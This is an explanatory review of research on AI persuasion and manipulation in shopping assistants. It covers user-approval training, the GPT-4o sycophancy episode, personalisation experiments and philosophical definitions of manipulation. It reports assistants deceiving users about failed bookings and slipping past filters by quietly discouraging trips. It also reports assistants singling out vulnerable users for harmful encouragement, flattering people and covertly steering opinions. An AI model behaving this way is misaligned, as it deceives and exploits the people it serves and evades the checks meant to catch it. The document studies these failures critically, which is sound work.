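El and Zou also tested the trained pitches on 38 people, showing them pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asking which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the text-feedback version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 probably overstates the certainty because it assumes that all 925 answers were independent, although each person gave about 24. The participants didn't buy anything or learn which claims were true.

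### Training on users' approval

An assistant can also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath its replies. This feedback costs the company almost nothing, and Amazon already uses it for its shopping assistant. It comes from a particular person who has just been talking to the model, unlike Meta's combined clicks.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the assistant to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

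The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user discussed a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. In the second, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the third, a user was unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, the assistant learned to agree with extreme political opinions. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

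At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in those conversations give sensible ratings, and only a small minority approve of harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

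The trained assistant could tell vulnerable users from others because each conversation began with background about the user. These descriptions implied that vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When shown two cases that differed only in these traits, the assistant gave harmful encouragement in one and sound advice in the other. The effect did not depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it, since other differences between the groups had the same effect.

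Training on approval can teach an assistant to give harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users approve of it, provided the assistant can identify them. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and 20 approve only of harmful encouragement. An assistant that cannot tell the groups apart gets 980 approvals for sound advice and 20 for encouragement, so training favours sound advice for everyone. An assistant that can tell them apart gets all 1,000 approvals by giving each group what it approves of. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that the minority would otherwise get from the majority's good judgement.

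The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter worked reliably. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about whether a booking had succeeded. The assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and this is harder for a user or a filter to recognise as a problem.

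The harmful models also often scored about the same as the original on standard published tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't make conversations about personal problems much safer, so a company relying on those tests might conclude that it had fixed the problem.

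When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They interpret this cautiously, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

### What simulated users can show

In both studies, the researchers decided what the audience would reward. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users approve of harmful replies, and they accept that their setup for users considering a harmful act was unrealistic. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and target vulnerable users, if such users exist and the model can recognise them. It cannot show how many real users would give a thumbs-up to bad advice.

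Their main reply is that a very small share would be enough. They did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They also point to a concurrent study in which models trained on human ratings misled their graders on factual and programming questions. Those graders should be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually knows nothing about the individual grader.

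Another weakness of simulated shoppers is that they cannot return a product, write an angry review or search for its specifications. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented claims, which would reduce the reward for deception. But commercial training data often have the same gap, because people click before they have seen the product and buy before they have used it. If the company records nothing after that, the model is still rewarded for a false claim that the buyer discovers a week later.

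The simulation may become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them. As El and Zou note, the actual buyer would then be a language model that reads pitches and picks one. A seller could practise on a very similar model as often as it liked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which approval from real users contributed to similar behaviour. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In an account published on 2 May, the company said the model had flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

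The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

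Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The episode shows that user approval can favour a worse assistant outside a simulation too, and that an A/B test based on approval may not reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence for Williams and colleagues' other findings. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the ratings, and OpenAI gave no indication that the model singled out vulnerable people. Afterwards, the company committed to blocking launches over such problems even when the A/B tests look good.

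## Personalisation: what can be tailored and how much it adds

Meta's AdLlama learned to write ads that get more clicks from readers in general. A recommender with data about each reader could write a different ad for each person. In most of the large experiments so far, tailoring the text to the reader made it little more persuasive than a good general message. Those experiments were about politics, however, and shopping differs from politics in ways that could change the result.

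### Three kinds of personalisation

"Personalisation" has at least three meanings. Suppose a shop wants to sell a $180 pair of noise-cancelling headphones to Priya, who commutes by train, and Tom, who works from home in a noisy flat.

| What the system fits to the person | Priya | Tom | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the message | Sees the standard ad, because people with similar browsing histories often buy headphones | Sees an ad for a kettle instead | Each shopper's past behaviour, and records of what similar people bought |
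| The wording | Reads that the headphones quieten a train carriage | Reads that they block out the neighbours during calls | At least one relevant fact or trait for each shopper, known in advance |
| The conversation | Says her last pair hurt her ears, and hears about the soft padding | Says $180 is too much, and hears that this is 25 cents a day over two years | What each shopper says in the chat, perhaps with memories of earlier chats or readings from sensors |

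Conventional recommenders already choose who sees what, and this clearly has value. For example, personalised rankings gave shoppers more surplus than a list of bestsellers. The dispute is mostly about how much tailored wording adds. A company that reports a gain from personalisation may mean a gain from selection, wording or conversation, and each needs its own comparison. To measure the effect of wording, an experimenter has to show some people the tailored text and others a good general text about the same product. The effect of conversation is harder to isolate, because a chat responds to the person and also usually contains much more information than a single ad.

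### Ads matched to personality

The main evidence for tailored wording in advertising comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024). *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven small experiments, with 1,788 people in total, that used ChatGPT and an earlier GPT-3 model to write messages for particular psychological traits. In the first experiments, participants compared an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" with one for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the ad for extraverts. Openness to new experience had a similar effect, but agreeableness had none. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

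In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), two groups, of 440 and 804 people, rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their own level of openness.

Most of these comparisons are between an ad that suits the reader and one that doesn't, so they cannot show whether tailoring beats a general ad. Matz and colleagues tested that only in their last experiment. ChatGPT wrote ads for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced trait, and everyone also read a general ad. Counting only the first ad each person saw, a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome raised the amount people said they would pay by $117, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from close to zero to roughly $230. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant.

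Nobody booked a trip. Tailoring tended to have a smaller effect on stated willingness to pay than on ratings of the ads, and actual spending is probably even harder to change. The comparison may also favour the tailored ads. The general ad came from the bare instruction to write a short ad for a weekend in Rome, and the paper's three tailored examples are all longer. The example for an unconscientious reader, which includes the line "who cares about schedules and plans?", has about 120 words, compared with 70 in the general ad.

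### A debate with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailoring in live debates. They had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

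The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data about them than when it was a human without that data. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Both figures combine the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates tailoring. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% relative to humans, which could have been chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 suggests that the data raised the odds by about 49%, enough to turn an even chance into 60%, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04).

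That is a large gain from six crude facts, and the estimate comes from only 150 debates in each condition. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not. The format may have made personal data unusually valuable. Participants argued an assigned side, so their writing did not necessarily reveal their beliefs. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left it little room to win by supplying more information.

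### Tests against a good general message

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages on 8,587 people in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, some read one tailored to the wrong facts, and some read a general message. The correctly tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points on average and the general ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, an effect also indistinguishable from zero.

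Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most convincing case for a policy may be the same for most people. GPT-4 may also predict a particular group's beliefs poorly and so write for a stereotype. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that the result does not show that tailoring cannot work, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

The messages fitted to the wrong facts raised support by only 3.12 points, about half as much as the general ones. In the personality experiments, a well-matched message could therefore look effective only because the badly matched one put people off, even if it was no better than a general message. Matz and colleagues accept that most of their experiments cannot distinguish this from a real benefit from matching. A seller with unreliable data might do better with one good ad for everyone.

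Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a general one. The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers put personal data in the model's instructions, trained a model on conversations that included it, or gave it to a reward model that picked the most promising of several replies. The data always included the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. The last two methods, which involved training, also used nine demographic and political facts.

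Personal data helped only slightly, adding an average of 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion across all three methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and an instruction to use facts and evidence added another 2.29. However, even the models without personal data could respond to whatever the person wrote during the conversation. A profile may add little once someone has explained their views, and it could add more to an ad that the person cannot answer.

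### Phone ads and charity appeals

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports newer experiments that are closer to commercial use. They compared ads written by language models with ads written by people for an imaginary phone. In the first experiment, 400 people chose among one-line ads aimed at readers high in openness or neuroticism. GPT-3.5's ads received 51.1% of the choices, about the same share as the human-written ads. In the second, 800 people chose between ads that used general appeals to authority, popularity, reason or scarcity, and the language models' ads were chosen 59.1% of the time.

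The two figures can't show that general appeals work better than tailored ones, because neither experiment compared a tailored ad with a general one, and the second used newer models and added AI-generated pictures. Meguellati and colleagues also say that the experiments' different measures rule out a direct comparison. In the first experiment, matching seemed to help with only one of the two traits. People high in openness rated the product 4.14 out of 5 after reading the GPT-3.5 ad for open people, while others who read the same ad gave it 3.71. People high in neuroticism responded to the ad written for them slightly less well than others did, though that difference could be due to chance.

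In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had participants read six social media posts for cancer charities and divide a real but small bonus of $0.10 between the charities and themselves. The posts, written by people or GPT-4.5, were either general, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to somebody else's. In the first study, with 658 people, posts tailored to the reader did not raise significantly more than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, each post tailored to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for each general post, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

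The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but had new human writers. In the first study, students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote for groups assigned to them. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves, which may be why tailoring helped in that study. Readers in both studies gave more likes to tailored human posts than to general human ones, but liked GPT-4.5's tailored and general posts about equally. The donation results do not confirm this explanation, because the gain from tailoring did not differ significantly between human and machine posts.

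Of these tests of tailored wording, only the charity studies measured behaviour instead of opinions, ratings or intentions. None of the tests measured purchases.

### What a conversation adds

A chatbot can respond to what someone says without a stored profile of them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chat with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% (2.94 percentage points) more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52% (3.60 points). Both gains are several times what personal data added. Argyle and colleagues, however, found no clear advantage for interactive messages. Where conversation does help, it may be partly because a nine-minute chat has room for more arguments than a short message.

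Evidence for that explanation comes from studies comparing how persuasive AI and people are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and humans, though results varied widely between studies. Newer models have outperformed people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare arguments on issues they had chosen. In text chats with members of the public, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

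The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies. Accuracy mattered much less, because participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. A shopping assistant could likewise become more persuasive by listing more product features, even false ones.

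The advantage also held for donations of real money in another of the experiments, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Effects on political opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

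A system could also adapt to things a person has not said. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put 24 people in a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the model received these readings and was instructed to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive conversations as 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole experiment, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when the model had the readings.

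These are large effects from a very small sample. The experiment also cannot show that the readings caused the effects, because the conversations without readings also lacked the instructions to adapt. In the adaptive conversations, the model asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might have made it sound more convincing regardless of the readings. Feeding the model another person's readings would have been a useful control.

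Personalisation may also change what people are willing to tell an assistant, an effect that a single-message experiment would miss. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Participants whose model used either their earlier conversations or their questionnaire answers sought advice and shared information differently from those with an unpersonalised model. If such a system led shoppers to confide more, it would have more information for tailoring later pitches, even if its first pitch was no better than a general one.

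### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen topic, so they do not show how often a chatbot would get the chance to persuade someone in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a chat about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

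The eight weeks shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the opinions are treated as yes-or-no votes, the shifts are roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create more openings. This scarcity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw over twice as many of its arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is also much weaker than a full discussion. The sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with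 212 in the open one.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages during the study as everyone else.

### Why shopping may differ

Customers come to a shopping assistant with questions about products, so it rarely has to wait for a chance to discuss them. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The weak effect of covert political persuasion is therefore little reason to think that a biased shopping assistant would be harmless.

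Tailored wording could also add more when selling products than when arguing for a policy. People who disagree about a policy may still find the same evidence convincing, but people buy headphones for different purposes, so the fact that matters most to one buyer may be useless to another. Matz and colleagues similarly suggest, about their own results, that a trip to Rome offers more to emphasise for different readers than a pair of sneakers does. Part of the extra persuasion would then come from telling people what they need to know.

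Shops also have better data. The political experiments relied mostly on demographic facts and stated opinions, which only loosely predict what will persuade a person. A large shop may have records of what someone has bought, what prices they have paid and which pitches they have ignored, and it can keep adjusting its messages based on the results. None of these experiments tested tailoring with such records.

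Other differences suggest that the effects would be smaller in shopping. A shopper has to spend $180 to buy headphones, whereas a survey participant only moves a slider. Shoppers can also read reviews or check a competitor's price, while participants in persuasion studies usually hear one side. Many shoppers already have a brand in mind, and in the debates with GPT-4 the personalised model's advantage was no longer statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

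Sellers only need a change of mind to last until checkout, so fading persuasion matters less to them than to political campaigns, which need it to last until election day. The donors to Save the Children may have returned to their old views within months, but the charity had already received their donations by then.

Even an effect as small as the one in the largest political study could be valuable to a shop. If tailored wording raised the shop's conversion rate from 3.0% to 3.1%, 10 million visitors would make 10,000 more purchases, and an ordinary A/B test could detect the difference. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as the vulnerable users whom simulated assistants learned to single out when trained on approval.

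## Persuasion, manipulation and the user's autonomy

The experiments on personalisation measured how much a message influenced people, not whether it did so fairly. A shopping assistant might raise sales by the same amount whether it tells dog owners which vacuum cleaner copes with hair or makes them ashamed of their carpets. Most philosophers would call the second approach manipulation, but they disagree about what makes it so. Some definitions cover almost any recommender that learns from clicks or sales, while others cover very few.

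### Five ways to sell a vacuum cleaner

Suppose Ana has a dog and asks a shop's AI assistant to help her choose between two vacuum cleaners, one at $200 and one at $350. Both pick up dog hair, but the cheaper one clogs every few weeks. In an earlier chat, she mentioned that her sister had complained about the smell in her flat. The assistant could push the expensive model in several ways.

| Kind of influence | What the assistant does | How it works on Ana |
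|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Writes that the $200 model clogs every few weeks and the $350 model doesn't | Gives her a true, relevant reason to weigh against the price |
| Nudging | Lists the $350 model first and preselects it, with the other one click away | Makes one option easier to choose and leaves the other open |
| Manipulation | Writes, "You wouldn't want your sister to notice the smell again" | Uses her embarrassment, which has no bearing on which model to buy |
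| Deception | Writes that the $200 model can't pick up dog hair | Gives her a false belief |
| Coercion | Threatens to delete her stored photographs unless she buys the $350 model | Leaves her only one reasonable option |

Authors draw the boundaries between these terms differently. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, whether rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs.

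El-Sayed and colleagues describe two ways manipulation can work. It can bypass reason by working outside the person's awareness, as when an assistant mentions a $600 vacuum cleaner first so that $350 seems cheap. It can also counter reason by stirring up a feeling, such as guilt, that the person is aware of but that pulls against her better judgement.

They also separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Honest persuasion can lead to harm. For example, someone might follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. On many accounts, manipulation does some harm in the process even if the outcome is good.

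Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein originally defined a nudge as something that steers people towards what is better for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Jesse and Jannach (2020) point out in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* that nearly every recommender changes how a choice is presented, because it has to put the items in some order and hides most of the catalogue. They list 87 nudging techniques, from default settings to reminders. Airline websites use similar techniques to sell extras, but these are not nudges by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, since they don't help the traveller. Preselecting the $350 model is therefore a nudge only if it is the better choice for Ana.

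Coercion is the least likely of the five in a shop, because an assistant seldom has anything to threaten the user with. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests a milder form, in which a recommender controls a user by hiding some of the options she relies on it to show her.

Real pitches mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client about his body, and a generated pitch can combine the two in one paragraph. The wording alone often doesn't show which is which. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. A filter that looks only for suspicious phrases will therefore flag some innocent messages and miss some manipulative ones, so a definition of manipulation has to refer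 to something beyond the text.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what had affected her choice. Jones and Bergen adopt a similar definition in their review of persuasion by language models. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, notes that on Susser et al.'s account, hiddenness makes an influence manipulative, and exploiting a weakness is only the means.

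The idea is that people can correct for influences they know about. Ana can discount a banner she recognises as an advertisement, but not the remark about her sister if she takes it for friendly concern and doesn't know that the assistant chose it because embarrassment had worked on similar customers. If she found out later, she would probably feel "played", as Susser and colleagues put it.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is entirely open. He imagines an expert in online advertising who has no plans for children and sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. In another example, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt.

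He also finds the consequences of the definition odd. If manipulation must stay hidden, a sly pitch stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it, even though the seller has done the same thing. Policymakers might then conclude that they should train shoppers to spot tricks instead of restraining the sellers who use them.

If a buyer sees through a pitch, Susser and colleagues would call it a failed attempt at manipulation. That is reasonable for a trick that doesn't work, but it fits the baby ads poorly because they worked.

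It is harder to say what a generative recommender must hide for its influence to count as covert. A user may know that she is talking to a sales tool without knowing which of her old remarks it has used, or that training on sales has shaped its wording. If her not knowing about the training is enough, almost everything a commercial assistant writes is covert, whereas almost nothing is if she only has to know that the shop wants to sell her something.

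### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's definition does not require secrecy and depends instead on why the manipulator chose a particular method. Someone manipulates another person if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk first called this influence "careless", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now speaks of indifference because "careless" wrongly suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

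On this view, even the true sentence about clogging could be manipulative if the assistant wrote it only because it sells. Klenk applies the definition to recommenders, arguing that a company uses one manipulatively if it sets it to show whatever holds people's attention, and not to give them reasons about what to buy or believe. The definition can also apply to software without intentions, because one can ask what function a message or button serves. Meta's AdLlama looks manipulative by this standard, however accurate its ads are, because its main reward was predicted clicks.

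Baidu's ad-writing model is a less clear case. Its final reward included correctness and relevance as well as predicted sales, so effectiveness does not fully explain its wording. But an accurate sentence can still leave out what matters most to a buyer, and the definition doesn't specify how much concern for the buyer's reasons would be enough.

Klenk accepts that the account needs more detail, and proposes a comparison that could help to detect indifference: how far does the system's output differ from what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular user? A company could try this by giving a second version of its assistant that aim. If both versions tell Ana about the clogging, that sentence gives little ground for complaint, but if only the version trained on sales mentions her sister, the remark looks like indifference.

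The definition's main drawback is its breadth. Klenk acknowledges a risk that generative AI would count as manipulative by nature, which would make the label useless for telling good systems from bad ones. The definition also covers parents who get small children to behave without explaining why. He accepts this because he treats "manipulation" as a neutral description and asks separately whether a given case is wrong. Calling a recommender manipulative in his sense therefore does not by itself imply that it does anything wrong.

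### Accounts that do not require a mind

A recommender may have no intentions in the human sense, and perhaps nobody at the company intended anything by a particular sentence it generated. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* therefore describes four aspects of manipulation that researchers could look for in software, without combining them into a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. If embarrassed customers buy more, a reward for sales creates an incentive to embarrass them. The system may still not learn to do this if it has too little data or training, and a system could also behave manipulatively by accident.

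A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. Saying so doesn't imply that the system is conscious or excuse its designers. One way to look for intent is to change the effects of the behaviour and see whether the behaviour adapts. If embarrassment stopped raising sales and the assistant, after retraining, no longer mentioned Ana's sister, that would suggest it had used the remark for its effect. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure intent in a language model.

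*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable test, because the question may prompt her to say she noticed something. *Harm* means that she is worse off than she would otherwise have been, so judging it requires choosing a baseline. For a recommender, the baseline could be random suggestions, a competitor's suggestions or no suggestions.

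The paper leans towards requiring that manipulation be covert. On its account, an influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. This excludes the open manipulation Klenk describes, and "coercion" seems too strong a word for ads for baby products.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation and deception solely by their effects. On his account, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put people in them and observe the result.

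Suppose 50% of shoppers pick the $350 vacuum cleaner without a pitch, and 70% pick it after reading one. A third group gets full information about both models and a day to think, and 40% of them endorse the expensive one. The pitch moved the share of shoppers choosing that model further from the informed figure, so it is manipulative on average. If the informed figure were 75%, the same pitch would have moved the share closer to it. The averages could hide shoppers whom the pitch pushed the wrong way, and somebody has to decide which information is relevant, but a company could run this test on its own assistant without settling any question about machine minds.

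### Four hard cases

The accounts give different verdicts on cases that a generative recommender could easily produce.

| Case | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | The four aspects | Effect on informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true message at a weak moment | Manipulative if she can't tell why it came then | Manipulative if only its effect explains the timing | Covert, with an incentive; harm uncertain | Manipulative if she would reject the purchase on reflection |
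| An openly pushy assistant | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not covert, so probably not manipulative | Manipulative if she buys what she would reject on reflection |
| A hidden push towards the product that is best for her | Manipulative | Manipulative if the method disregards her reasons | Covert, but harm is doubtful | Not manipulative if she would endorse the choice |
| A system that nobody intended to be manipulative | Doubtful, because the definition requires intention | Manipulative | Possibly manipulative | Depends on the effect |

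Susser and colleagues discuss a version of the first case. Showing a psychiatrist's contact details to visitors to a health website is unobjectionable, since the information is useful. But they condemn showing the ad to people suspected of having depression only at the hours when they are thought to feel worst. The ad's wording is the same in both situations, so checking whether an assistant's claims are true would not detect this kind of manipulation. An investigator would need records of when the system sent each message and what information it had at the time.

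Timing can also serve the user. An umbrella ad shown just before rain reaches her when she has the most reason to buy. On the indifference account, whether the ad is manipulative therefore depends on what explains its timing.

In the second case, an assistant announces that it earns a commission and will keep asking until Ana says yes. She isn't deceived, and because she can close the window, she is hardly coerced either. Yet she may buy the vacuum cleaner just to end the conversation. When users said goodbye to companion chatbots, the clingier replies were often about as open. Secrecy seems the wrong test here, and Klenk's account better explains why people object to such assistants.

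The third case separates concern for how people decide from concern for outcomes. Susser and colleagues hold that even well-meant manipulation harms its target, though a large enough benefit may justify it. Tarsney's definition would allow the push if Ana would endorse the choice under semi-ideal conditions. It would not allow an assistant to push her towards what experts think best if she would reject that choice even after learning everything relevant. Tarsney opposes such paternalism by AI because it would mean promoting the values of developers or regulators. If the assistant steered her to the right product with a false statement, it would still be deceiving her.

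Automated A/B testing, which picks whichever version sells best, is a realistic example of the fourth case. Klenk describes a website owner who lets such a tool install the winning design without looking closely at it. The design turns out to contain a trick that nobody intended. Definitions of manipulation that require intent do not easily cover this, although most manipulation by recommenders would probably arise this way. The owner's indifference is easy to establish, and so is the effect on buyers if someone measures it.

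No single account handles all four cases well. A commercial system can be judged by its reward under the indifference account or by its results under Tarsney's, and outsiders could in principle check both. Users tend to resent secrecy, but it is hard to define for a system whose workings almost no user understands. The choice of account also matters for legal bans on manipulation, which need a test that a court can apply.

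### The argument from autonomy

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. An autonomous person can think through her options and act on her conclusions, and she would endorse her goals and reasons as her own if she reflected on them. She doesn't have to reflect on every purchase, as long as she could. They see financial loss as a further harm, which results because people who can't decide for themselves are worse at protecting their interests.

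Combined with Klenk's point about indifference, their view gives an argument against generative recommenders in four premises:

1. The system selects messages by their effect on behaviour, and not by whether they give the user good reasons.
2. It does this using knowledge that the user lacks.
3. Choices produced in this way are less the user's own.
4. Making her choices less her own wrongs her, even when the purchase is good.

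One objection to the first premise is that giving good reasons may be what persuades people. Facts and evidence made language models more persuasive in the political experiments, so a system that learns from results might learn to give reasons. But if people can barely tell true claims from false ones, training would reward the appearance of evidence about as much as real evidence. The premise fairly describes how such systems select messages when they are rewarded only for results, though any particular message may still give good reasons.

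Ordinary advertisers have also always chosen messages for their effect and known more than their customers. Tarsney gives the example of a carmaker that mentions a safety award but omits a more credible one won by a competitor. Society tolerates this, so the second premise seems too broad.

Tarsney replies that the tolerance depends on conditions that AI may remove. People expect advertisers to exaggerate and can adjust for it, because they understand other people fairly well and are roughly their equals in intelligence. They lack this understanding of AI systems, and may come to trust them as blindly as drivers trust a navigation app, which could easily route them past a particular restaurant. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can adapt to each reply, shift someone's views in steps too small to notice over a long relationship, and hold far more conversations than anyone could review.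 Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may come in degrees, and that targeted online advertising may make an old problem worse.

These replies show that the knowledge gap could become much more dangerous than it is in ordinary advertising. The evidence that it has already done so is weaker, because personal data added little to persuasion in the largest political study. However, the researchers in that study had no shop purchase records.

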